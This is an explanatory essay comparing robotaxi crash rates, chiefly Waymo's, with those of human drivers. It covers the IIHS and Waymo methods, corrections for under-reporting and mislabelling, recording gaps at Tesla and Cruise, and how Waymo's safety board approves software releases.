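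The number of insurance claims depends on people's decisions as well as on driving. Someone has to ask for money and an insurer has to expect to pay, so a change in how readily a company settles would change the number of claims even if driving stayed the same.

### The IIHS study

Waymo increases the human crash figures to include an estimate of the injury crashes that people do not report. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurers' research institute IIHS, instead leaves the human figures unchanged and removes the automated-vehicle crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

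The study began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every Level 4 operator, and reduced them to 977 separate incidents. It excluded 239 because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or the event was too minor to count as a crash, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. It excluded two more because they lacked a usable account, which left 736.

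The three researchers then read the account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they did not. An airbag deployment always qualified. A complaint of pain usually did not if the person then left the scene. Including the crashes they marked "maybe", the researchers judged 22% reportable: 89 involving Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.

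Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so it is the only one whose crash rate can be calculated. Of its 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.1 per million, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, and its single-vehicle crash rate was 85% lower.

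Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Even if their braking surprises the drivers behind them, it has not raised the rate at which Waymo's cars are rear-ended above the rate for human drivers.

The results differ between cities. IIHS found Waymo's crash rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, human drivers would have about 2 crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would greatly change the Austin result.

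The 68% reduction also depends on the researchers' idea of a reasonable person. When Jang had a language model apply written criteria to the crashes in the IIHS sample, it classified about 27% as reportable. If the same increase applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the count would be about 79 instead of 64, and the reduction would be about 61%.

### Why IIHS and Waymo report different figures

Waymo told Claims Journal that the IIHS study validated its earlier finding of 79% fewer injury crashes. The comparable IIHS figure is 81% for injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's. The study's 68% figure covers a wider group of crashes, including many without injuries.

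The two ways of handling unreported crashes can give the same result. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes and report 68 to police, while a driverless fleet has 20 over the same distance. Waymo's method compares 20 with 100 and finds a reduction of 80%. The IIHS method removes the fleet crashes that a person would not have reported. If it removes 32% of them, it compares 13.6 with 68 and also finds 80%. If it removes only 2 of the 20, it compares 18 with 68 and finds 74%. The methods agree only when the share of fleet crashes removed equals the share of human crashes that go unreported.

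Excluding Austin, where IIHS had very few Waymo miles, the two sets of results differ most in San Francisco. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's current data show 90% fewer injury crashes. The outcomes and periods differ, but geography probably explains part of the gap too. IIHS used crashes and mileage for the whole urbanized area, which extends well beyond the city, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its taxis use. Comparing Waymo's cars with drivers on roughly the same streets is more useful for judging how well the cars drive, but it relies on more modelling. California's missing property-damage crashes would also lower the human rate in the IIHS comparison and make Waymo look worse. They can't explain the whole gap, though, since the reduction in Los Angeles was 71% with the same state records.

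### Comparing crash types without mileage

Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing the kinds of crashes that occur instead of how often they occur. This needs no mileage data, so the comparison can include companies that do not publish any. Jang used data on 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and compared the 576 that occurred in driverless operation with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles.

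Under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times. These results fit Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The result for turning crashes is less certain because a language model had to identify them from the companies' written accounts, and a check without the model did not confirm the difference in every version of the analysis.

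The share of crashes that are of a given type cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them single-vehicle, and a fleet has 200 over the same distance, also with 20 single-vehicle. The fleet's single-vehicle share is 10%, half the human share of 20%, although the fleet has as many single-vehicle crashes and twice as many crashes overall.

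Jang also found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were struck, while for human drivers the ratio is 1. This is evidence of good driving only if other drivers rear-end driverless cars about as often as they rear-end anyone else. A car that brakes abruptly and gets hit more often as a result would have a better ratio because it caused more crashes. The IIHS figures on rear-end crashes make that explanation unlikely for Waymo, but showing this required mileage data.

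### The main objections

Waymo employed everyone who wrote the 7.1-million-mile paper, and it supplies the mileage in every comparison of its crash rates. The IIHS study is the best answer to this concern, but it is not completely independent. Teoh and Kidd had earlier joined Waymo researchers in writing Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), *RAVE checklist*, a set of recommendations for such studies. Carol Flannagan, the University of Michigan researcher whose praise for the method appears in the June update from Waymo (2026), had also helped write the checklist. A mistaken assumption shared by these researchers could affect all of their results, although agreement on method is not a conflict of interest.

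Outsiders can at least calculate how much Waymo would have to falsify its data to make equal performance look like an 82% reduction. It would need to have driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports, or to have omitted more than 800 injury crashes that federal law probably required it to report. Smaller errors are possible, but they would not reverse the result.

The benchmark partly accounts for the cars driving on favourable roads. It leaves out freeways and adjusts for the fleet's driving in the dense parts of each city, where human crash rates are higher. The cars still have some advantage from weather. In 2023 Waymo's operational design domain excluded heavy rain and thick fog, while human drivers' annual crash totals include bad weather. That probably matters little in Phoenix and more in Atlanta. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since built freeway benchmarks in *From Stoplights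 to On-Ramps*, but Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to use them yet.

The human average in these comparisons includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that those drivers are on the road, so they belong in any estimate of what its cars change. It also says that a rate for sober drivers is hard to calculate because nobody has good figures on how many miles impaired people drive. If impaired drivers had 30% of injury crashes on 3% of the miles (invented figures), removing them would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to 2.72 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 75%. The average is a reasonable benchmark for public policy, but a sober, careful person choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi should expect a smaller benefit than it suggests.

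Waymo's cars are also newer than most cars on the road, with better brakes and crash protection. The second Swiss Re study accounted for this by also comparing them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars, compared with 88% and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. Newer cars had fewer claims than the average car, but the difference was much smaller than Waymo's.

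Empty cars complicate injury rates more seriously, because they account for about half of driverless crashes and have no passengers to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, and attributed about 42% of that gap to empty cars. Waymo points out that its reduction in airbag deployments, which don't depend on having a passenger, is about the same as its reduction in injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the overall result, but it doesn't measure a passenger's risk of being hurt.

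The hardest objection to answer is that there are too few fatal crashes. Waymo relies on the 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but most such crashes are not fatal, so the figure is weak evidence about deaths alone. If both of the fatal crashes known from the period are among Waymo's three such crashes, two thirds of them killed someone. For human drivers, the share is probably below a tenth. Three crashes are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show why the 95% can't be taken as a reduction in deaths.

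Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulations only cover crashes that human drivers had, they cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, provides human fatal crash rates for the 50 most populous US urban areas, which could be used in a later comparison.

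### Other operators and other cities

None of these percentages describes driverless cars in general. Chen and Shladover compared Waymo and Cruise with Uber's human drivers in San Francisco, excluding freeways. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate than the Uber drivers, and Cruise's had a higher one. The samples were too small to prove either difference, but the results don't support applying one company's crash rate to another, even in the same city.

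Cruise announced 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. That works out to about 23 collisions per million miles, compared with its human ride-hail benchmark of 65. Chen and Shladover's rate for Uber drivers was 15.5 per million miles, and Cruise's rate was nearly 50% higher than that.

A driverless fleet's crash rate depends on its operator's software and sensors, the streets the operator chooses to serve, and its rules for stopping in bad weather. Another operator may differ in all of these, so Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the driverless vehicles they studied.

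Even Waymo's results in one city are an imperfect guide to its results in another, which is a problem for an insurer that has to set a price before the first local crash. Jang's insurance model combines a city's own record with the average across all cities. Using data on 648 Waymo crashes and 116 million miles in four cities, the model gave each city's own record a weight of 0.12 to 0.46 and the average the remaining weight. Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with similar streets and traffic, but estimated that detecting whether this improves the predictions would require data from about twelve cities. An operator entering its first city has no record from other cities to use.

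## How counting errors change the estimate and the decision

Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers correct the human crash count for missing events but usually treat the operator's count as complete. That is a fair starting assumption when the operator has detailed sensor logs and a legal duty to report, but every recording system misses some events and records some that never happened. When the estimated rate is near a safety limit, a fairly small counting error can decide whether a release passes.

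### From the recorded count to the true rate

Let r be the true event rate, m the miles driven, s the recording completeness (the share of true events that appear in the data) and f the rate of false records. A false record might be a duplicate filing, a crash that happened while a person was driving, or a pothole that the software took for a collision. The fleet has mr true events on average and records smr of them, along with mf false ones, so

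expected count = m(sr + f)

Putting the recorded count k in place of the expected count and solving for r gives the corrected estimate:

r ≈ (k ÷ m − f) ÷ s

Suppose a fleet records 10 events in 5 million miles, or 2 per million. If the records include 80% of the true events and no false ones, the corrected rate is 2.5 per million. If they also include 0.4 false events per million miles, the two errors cancel and the corrected rate is 2. If the operator then deleted the false records without improving detection, its published rate would fall to 1.6 per million and become less accurate.

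An analyst cannot estimate s from the count alone. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) addresses this problem for tuberculosis cases in Brazil. In its model, the recorded count follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the true rate multiplied by the probability of reporting, so a high rate with poor recording can produce the same data as a low rate with good recording. Patterns in the data are ambiguous for the same reason. If a fleet records fewer collisions at night, its cars may have had fewer collisions, or they may have failed to record more of them. The analyst needs outside information, such as a set of events known to be complete or a well-supported estimate of s.

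### More miles around a biased value

Collecting more data does not correct for unrecorded collisions. Suppose a system has a true rate of 4.5 collisions per million miles, the limit is 4, and the records contain 80% of collisions. As the miles accumulate, the recorded rate will settle at 3.6. If the developer passes the system when the 95% upper confidence bound on the recorded rate is below the limit, then with enough miles the system will pass even though its true rate is above the limit.

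| Miles | Typical recorded count | 95% confidence interval, per million miles | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 18 | 2.1 to 5.7 | 9% |
| 50 million | 180 | 3.1 to 4.2 | 40% |
| 500 million | 1,800 | 3.4 to 3.8 | over 99% |

If the records were complete, a system above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing at any of these distances, but with a fifth of the collisions missing, it passes a long test almost every time. More miles narrow the interval around the undercounted rate of 3.6, just as billions of simulated miles narrow it around an estimate that contains the simulator's error.

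### A release near the limit

Under the same limit of 4 per million, the release passes for the fleet with 10 recorded events in 5 million miles. An expected count of 16.96 would produce 10 or fewer events only 5% of the time, so the upper bound is 16.96 ÷ 5 = 3.39 per million. If the records contain only 80% of the events, the developer has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it to 4.24, and the release fails.

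The break-even completeness is 3.39 ÷ 4, or about 85%. Completeness can easily change enough to cross such a threshold. Stoner and colleagues report that inventory studies, which compare separate registers of cases, estimated that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of its tuberculosis cases in three successive years. At those levels of completeness, the release would pass, then fail, then pass again.

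A developer has to estimate s, the share of events that appear in its data. Suppose an auditor collects 50 events from police reports, insurance claims and passenger complaints, and finds 40 of them in the developer's data. The estimate of s is 80%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 90%, and the release would pass if s were 90%.

A cautious way to include this uncertainty is to take a 97.5% bound on each quantity, which gives 3.68 for the recorded rate and 66% for s. Each bound is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so at least one is wrong at most 5% of the time. Dividing the rate bound by the bound on s gives 5.5 per million. A less strict method draws many pairs of values that fit the count and the audit, divides each pair, and takes the figure that 95% of the results fall below.

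| Treatment of s | Upper bound, per million miles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assume complete records | 3.39 | Pass |
| Treat s as exactly 80% | 4.24 | Fail |
| Average over values that fit the audit | about 4.4 | Fail |
| Take a cautious bound on both quantities | 5.5 | Fail |

Particle physicists have the same difficulty with detectors that register only some of the particles passing through them. *Limits, discovery and cut optimization for a Poisson process* (Lundberg, Conrad and colleagues, 2009) presents a program for this problem. One of its settings takes the same inputs, an observed count and the number of test events the detector caught out of a known total. For each candidate rate, the program finds the value of s that best fits both the count and the test, and rejects the rate if that fit is too poor. The method gives about 4.1 here, which also puts the release over the limit, although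 it relies on a large-sample approximation that gives slightly low values with only 10 events.

### Wrong approval and wrong delay

Whether failing this test should stop the release depends on how much harm each possible mistake would cause. Suppose the release would drive 20 million miles in the next six months, replacing human drivers who have 4 collisions per million miles. If its true rate is 6, approving it adds 40 collisions. If its true rate is 2, delaying it for six months allows 40 collisions it would have prevented.

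With p as the probability that the release is over the limit, approval makes sense if

p × (cost of wrong approval) < (1 − p) × (cost of wrong delay)

If a wrong approval and a wrong delay are equally bad, a developer should approve whenever p is below 50%. Requiring p below 5% means treating a wrong approval as 19 times as bad as a wrong delay. For the example release, an assessor who began with every rate equally likely would put p at about 1% with complete records and about 10% after the audit. After the audit, she would still approve the release if she thought a wrong approval was less than about nine times as bad as a wrong delay.

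A wrong approval should, for good reasons, count as worse than a wrong refusal. Teoh and colleagues point out that single crashes were enough to shut down two programmes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, and a closed programme cannot prevent future collisions. Failing to record collisions also delays the discovery that an approval was wrong. If an operator records 80% of collisions and plans to withdraw a release after 60 recorded ones, about 75 will have happened by then.

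Delaying a release can also cause harm. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the American association of state highway safety offices complained that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. But the harm from delay depends on robotaxis replacing human driving, and Teoh and colleagues caution that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. If only half of the 20 million miles replaced human miles, even the good release would prevent 40 collisions and have 40 of its own, so delaying it would not change the total number of collisions.

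### Minor events recorded as serious

Errors in severity labels can inflate the count of serious events because minor events far outnumber serious ones. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 minor events and 5 serious ones, and reviewers wrongly mark 1% of the minor events as serious. Those 10 errors triple the count of serious events, from 5 to 15. Marking 1% of the serious events as minor would lower the count by only 0.05 on average.

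The 10 false entries also remain even if the system improves. A second fleet with 1,000 minor events and 1 serious one would appear to have 11 serious events. It actually has 80% fewer serious events than the first fleet, but it would appear to have only 27% fewer.

Real data are about as lopsided. Of the 736 crashes in the IIHS study, 641 had no reported injury and 6 had a serious one. Mislabelling 1% of the 641 as serious would roughly double the number of serious crashes. In another 20 crashes, the highest injury severity was unknown, though not fatal. If three of those were serious, the count would rise by half.

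A model can have high overall accuracy and still miscount rare events. The language model that Jang used to read crash accounts matched the reported injury severity in 97.9% of the 623 crashes that could be checked, but an error rate of 2.1% is large compared with a category that makes up less than 1% of crashes. The model was also 87% accurate overall at identifying the striking vehicle, even though it missed most of the cases in which the automated vehicle struck the other one.

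An analyst can correct a category's count if she knows two figures: precision, the share of records with the label that deserve it, and recall, the share of true cases that received it. The corrected count is

recorded count × precision ÷ recall

For the first fleet, this gives 15 × (5 ÷ 15) ÷ 1 = 5. Jang used the same correction for single-vehicle crashes, where precision was 84% and recall 100%. The correction lowered the single-vehicle share of driverless crashes from 0.19–0.56 times the human share to 0.16–0.48 times, so the labelling errors had made the difference look smaller.

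Precision depends on how common the true cases are, so one fleet's precision cannot be applied to another. It is one third in the first fleet and one eleventh in the second. Using the first fleet's precision for the second would give an estimate of 3.7 serious events instead of 1.

### Unequal recording in a comparison

A comparison with human drivers has a completeness on each side. Let the driverless and human rates be r₁ and r₂ and their completeness s₁ and s₂. Without false records,

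recorded ratio = (s₁r₁) ÷ (s₂r₂) = true ratio × (s₁ ÷ s₂)

Counting errors cancel only if the driverless and human counts omit the same share of events, which rarely happens. IIHS explains that companies risk business consequences if they fail to report a qualifying crash, while ordinary drivers may not report one in order to protect their insurance premiums. If injury crash records were complete for driverless vehicles but only 68% complete for human drivers, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would appear 47% more dangerous.

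Once researchers have corrected the human figure, any crashes missing from the operator's records make the fleet look safer than it is. A fleet no safer than human drivers would appear 20% safer if it recorded only 80% of its crashes. RAND calculated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles of test driving, but here the missing records alone would produce the apparent improvement. The same undercount changes a large difference much less. A fleet that actually has 75% fewer crashes than human drivers would appear to have 80% fewer.

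*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a paper on extracting data from police crash narratives, cites research showing that under-reporting varies widely by country, severity and type of road user. A single correction for unreported human crashes can therefore be right for the total but wrong for cyclists or for minor injuries. Teoh and colleagues note that adding unreported human crashes to the benchmark also assumes that those crashes resemble the minor ones that companies report.

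In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, although its overall rate was much lower. Companies had to report any contact with a cyclist, however slight, so Teoh and colleagues expect the federal files to contain more very minor cases than police records do. This difference in reporting could have raised Waymo's figure, but so could chance, because the figure comes from three crashes and its confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 269% above it.

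### Errors linked to danger

So far s has been the same for every event. It would be more worrying if the most dangerous events were the most likely to go unrecorded. A car that fails to perceive an object may hit it and, because of the same failure, not log the collision, particularly if the object is light and the jolt is small.

Suppose a fleet records 95% of its collisions with objects that the software had detected, but only 20% of those with objects it had not. An update then improves the car's manoeuvring and damages its perception:

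| Collisions per million miles | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| With detected objects | 8 | 6 |
| With undetected objects | 2 | 6 |
| True total | 10 | 12 |
| Recorded total | 8.0 | 6.9 |

The true rate rises by 20% while the recorded rate falls by 14%. An audit from before the update would not correct this, because it would have found 80% completeness, and completeness is now below 58%.

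The best documented recording gap concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-supervised Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) found that gaps in Tesla's telemetry left the true crash rate with Autopilot engaged uncertain. A Tesla can send crash data only if it has a suitable mobile connection and its antenna survives the crash. Even then, Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that fire an airbag, a seat belt pretensioner or the pedestrian protection system in the bonnet. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA's investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry, and concluded that the company did not know of every crash, or even every severe one.

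Tesla usually publishes its crash rates as miles per deployment of such a device, so a crash without one is not a missing event, and the 18% is not an estimate of s. But if someone compared Tesla's figure with all police-reported crashes, and only 18% of Tesla's crashes counted, a system exactly as dangerous as human drivers would look more than five times safer. Losing the antenna can also cause Tesla to miss a crash that meets its own definition. A more violent impact is presumably more likely to break the antenna, so the share of crashes missed may rise with severity, although NHTSA did not measure how many crashes Tesla missed or how severe they were.

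The same telemetry could make Tesla look worse than other carmakers, most of which learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims. Lin and colleagues warn in general terms that unequal access to telemetry can look like a difference in performance. NHTSA judged that telemetry did not fully explain the difference in crash reports, and its finding also drew on the circumstances of individual crashes. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The recorded crashes are enough to establish the fault, even if other crashes are missing from the data.

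NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a newer investigation, comes closer to the case of a car that misses both the object and the event. It examined crashes in glare and airborne dust or fog involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, another driver-supervised system. In the additional crashes that investigators found in Tesla's responses, the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA did not say that the perception failures caused the gaps in the records.

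A perception failure can also make a vehicle record an event incorrectly. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. She dropped out of view of the robotaxi's lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The robotaxi ran over her. Its software classified the impact as a side collision, according to a recall filing with NHTSA, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her along.

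### When the type of failure is missing

Even an exact count of failures can mislead if the log does not record their type. Salako and Muhammad studied this problem in software that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by stopping a safe manoeuvre (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a missed hazard). Some logs record which type of failure occurred, while others record only that there was one.

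Conservative Bayesian inference gives the number of correct decisions an assessor needs before she can be 95% confident that the total failure probability is below a limit. She begins 90% confident that the software fails at most once in about 9 billion decisions. As long as no failures occur, there are none to label, so the missing labels have no effect and every assessor needs the same amount of evidence.

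A single failure greatly changes the result. Suppose it comes after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that something failed can regain 95% confidence after roughly 10 billion further decisions without a failure. An assessor who knows which of two types of failure occurred may need about 10 trillion, or 1,000 times as many. This figure assumes that each type has a probability of at least 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). If she can set a minimum only for the two types combined, no number of correct decisions will restore her confidence.

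Knowing that a failure was a missed hazard makes recovery harder, because a very good monitor might produce almost nothing but false alarms. Without labels, an assessor knows only that a failure occurred, which would happen occasionally with such a monitor. If she knows that the monitor missed a hazard, the failure is strong evidence that the software is bad, because a good monitor of this kind would almost never miss one. If she can't exclude a good monitor that never misses hazards, the worst-case prior puts all of its favourable probability on that monitor, and one missed hazard reduces that probability to zero.

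An assessor who doesn't know the type of each failure can calculate her confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest result. With two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each. Salako and Muhammad prove that this method stays conservative, whereas ignoring the types may not.

They study software classifications, not crashes per mile, and do not convert one into the other. They also do not model noisy labels or uncertain counts, so their factor of 1,000 is not a correction for a collision rate.

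### Measuring and reducing the errors

An independent audit is the most direct way to estimate s. The auditor should find events from sources outside the developer's detection system, such as police files, insurance claims, hospital records, towing invoices or street cameras, and then look for each one in the developer's data. But these sources also favour serious and obvious crashes. If an operator records 95% of the crashes that police attend and 60% of the rest, an audit based on police files alone will estimate s at 95%. The auditor therefore needs several kinds of source and a separate estimate for each level of severity.

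Audits can check for wrong labels as well as missing events. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) describes a study of misclassified intersection crashes in Iowa that cut the error rate by 54% by combining the written accounts with the coded fields. It adds that the study did not test the method on another agency's records.

Seeded test events cover cases that outside sources are unlikely to contain. On a test track, staff can drive a car into soft objects, including some that its perception software has been set to ignore, and count how many collisions reach the final database. They can also drive over potholes and kerbs to estimate how often the same system records false collisions. The reviewers should not know which cases are tests.

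Jang ran a similar test on text by editing 50 crash accounts. Adding a fact that should make a crash reportable to police, such as an injury or an airbag deployment, raised the language model's rating in 94% to 100% of cases. But when an edit stated that neither vehicle was damaged, the model lowered its rating in only 13 of 24 cases. Seeded events like these can reveal errors in both directions, but only for the kinds of event the tester includes.

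Having a second reviewer check the recorded events takes little work when the category is rare. In the example with 15 recorded serious events, the reviewer has to read only 15 cases to remove most of the 10 false ones. Finding serious events among the 1,000 recorded as minor takes far more reading. Comparing what two independent reviewers find also gives a rough estimate of how many events both missed. If one finds 40 events, the other finds 35 and 28 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50. Together they found 47, so about 3 are still missing.

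That calculation fails if both reviewers rely on an account that leaves out a relevant fact. Jang found that 18 of 241 accounts of injury crashes did not mention the injury, and 20 of 112 accounts of crashes with an airbag deployment did not mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS checked their joint judgements by looking for signs of police involvement. They found them in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the reportable ones, and took this to mean that their coding was consistent and, if anything, too strict on the driverless cars. By those percentages, however, police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. The researchers may therefore have undercounted even though they agreed with each other, but police may also attend a robotaxi crash that they would ignore if it involved an ordinary car.

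The confidence bound should include any remaining counting error. A developer can set the required audit before it counts the events, use a lower s for types of collision that its sensors may miss, and repeat the audit after any update that affects perception or logging. For the release with 10 recorded events in 5 million miles, the cautious method would require the audit to find all 44 known events in the developer's data. If the audit found only 43, the upper bound would be about 4.2 per million, and the release would fail.

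## How Waymo approves a release

A board of Waymo executives decides whether a release goes into service. The predicted collision rate is one of twelve criteria the board considers. Waymo has published three accounts of how it prepares for these decisions, in 2018, 2020 and 2025, and mileage has a different role in each.

### From total miles to predicted rates

In April 2018 Waymo asked California for permission to test cars with nobody at the wheel. Its *Application Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018) covered 52 minivans that would drive by day and night, in fog and light rain, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph. In the introduction, Waymo cited 5 million miles on public roads, more than a billion simulated miles a year and thousands of other tests, but did not say how many collisions or takeovers had happened in those miles. California required Waymo to certify that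 it had tested the cars under conditions like those they would meet and had reasonably determined that they were safe. The state's form did not require a collision or takeover rate.

Even with no deaths, five million miles gives an upper confidence bound of 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate. Waymo also drove those miles over nearly a decade, while its software was changing and mostly with a safety driver on board. The miles were evidence of Waymo's experience, but it could not use them to determine how often its cars would crash without a driver.

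Waymo (2020) published its method for judging readiness in October 2020. By then its vehicles had driven more than 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of those were driverless. At the rate Waymo now uses for Phoenix, human drivers would have about 0.14 injury crashes in 74,000 miles, so the driverless record alone could provide very little evidence about safety.

Waymo therefore relied on what it called simulated deployments, which estimate how a release would have performed driving unsupervised. Running the new software on recordings of old drives covers many miles quickly. Simulating what would have happened if a human had not taken over is slower but more credible, because the software actually drove most of the way.

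Either method gives a collision rate for each level of severity. Waymo compared these rates with a human benchmark for the same kind of driving, giving the most weight to the most severe collisions. It did not think it was enough for a computer to pass an ordinary driving test or to never drive drunk or drowsy. Waymo called its performance criteria "conservative" and "rate-based", but it published no numbers for them. Its managers then used their judgement to combine the results.

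### The twelve criteria

The 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues is much more specific about what Waymo examines. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a summary for the public, the company carries out a review before a safety-relevant software update, a move into a new area or the introduction of a new vehicle. The review uses twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards in the vehicle, its driving and the service, and whether engineers have dealt with them |
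| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a model driver when another road user starts the conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
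| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could injure someone badly |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Remaining risks, and whether staff resolve them on time |
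| Field safety | Monitoring of the service, and readiness to suspend it |

Some criteria concern the quality and completion of Waymo's work more than the car's driving. Others use their own rates. For impeded progress, for example, Waymo compares the frequency and length of improper stops with a target and estimates how many collisions such stops might cause.

Waymo first uses a new criterion for information only, and may later make it part of the formal review. The reviewers also see a "hillclimbing report", a set of measures that engineers try to improve from one release to the next.

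### Predicted collision risk

Miles driven matter most in the fifth criterion. Waymo adds up actual and counterfactually simulated collisions from tests of the new release and from the operation of earlier releases that behave similarly enough to the new one. It divides the total by the miles driven and compares the rate at each severity level with a human benchmark adjusted to match the driving.

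For a hypothetical release with 5 million test miles, the reviewers would have to interpret results like these. Rates are per million miles, and severity again runs from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possibly critical injuries).

| Severity | Actual collisions | Simulated collisions | Predicted rate | 95% upper bound | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 9 | 11 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 10 |
| S1 | 2 | 8 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4 |
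| S2 and S3 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Favarò and colleagues ask how confident Waymo can be in the difference between the predicted rate and the benchmark. For S0 and S1, even the upper bound on the predicted rate is below the human rate. For the most severe collisions, the release could be as safe as human drivers or more than four times as dangerous, and 5 million miles is too few to tell which. This is a good reason for a separate high-severity assessment, which looks at how the system performs in dangerous situations without waiting for them to occur on the road.

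The bounds also account only for chance. If the simulation missed three S1 collisions, the S1 count should be 13 instead of 10, and its upper bound would rise to 4.1, just above the benchmark.

Waymo also compares the release with its predecessors. Suppose the previous release had 15 S1 collisions in 10 million miles, or 1.5 per million. The new rate of 2.0 is still half the human benchmark, but an update may have made the driving worse. The increase could also be due to chance, since if the two releases were equally good, the new one would look at least this much worse about 30% of the time. Waymo tries to match changes in the rate to specific engineering work. If the extra collisions all involve lane changes, and engineers have just rewritten the lane-changing software, chance is a less likely explanation.

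Finally, Waymo looks at particular kinds of interaction, because an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. If an update cut rear-end collisions from 8 to 3 but raised collisions with cyclists from 1 to 4, the total would fall from 9 to 7 even though the new release looked worse for cyclists.

### From the methodology owners to the Safety Board

Three groups of Waymo staff take part in approving a release. Before the evaluation starts, the methodology owners, the specialists responsible for each method of assessment, recommend targets for the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff turns these recommendations into guidance, which the Safety Board then approves or changes. In 2020 Waymo described the board as executives from its safety, engineering and product teams.

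Setting targets in advance makes it harder to choose a target that the release happens to meet. Once the results are in, each owner writes and presents a report. The owner responsible for collision risk might report a rate well below the human benchmark, but warn that very few of the miles were driven in fog. The steering committee considers all the reports and drafts a recommendation, perhaps to approve the release but exclude dense fog from its operational design domain for now. The Safety Board makes the final decision and is accountable for it.

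The committee and the board judge the criteria qualitatively because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. This seems hard to avoid. A 10% lower collision rate and an unresolved security flaw have no common unit, and any formula that combined them would depend on somebody's judgement of their relative importance. But two sensible boards could reach different decisions from the same twelve reports.

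### Mileage caps and phased rollout

Approval also covers how Waymo may use the release. The board can restrict the conditions in which the cars drive, set a maximum mileage for the fleet, divide that mileage between cities and spread the rollout over time. Waymo was already releasing software in stages in 2017. It tried new software on a few cars, first on a private track and then on a set public route, before installing it across the fleet.

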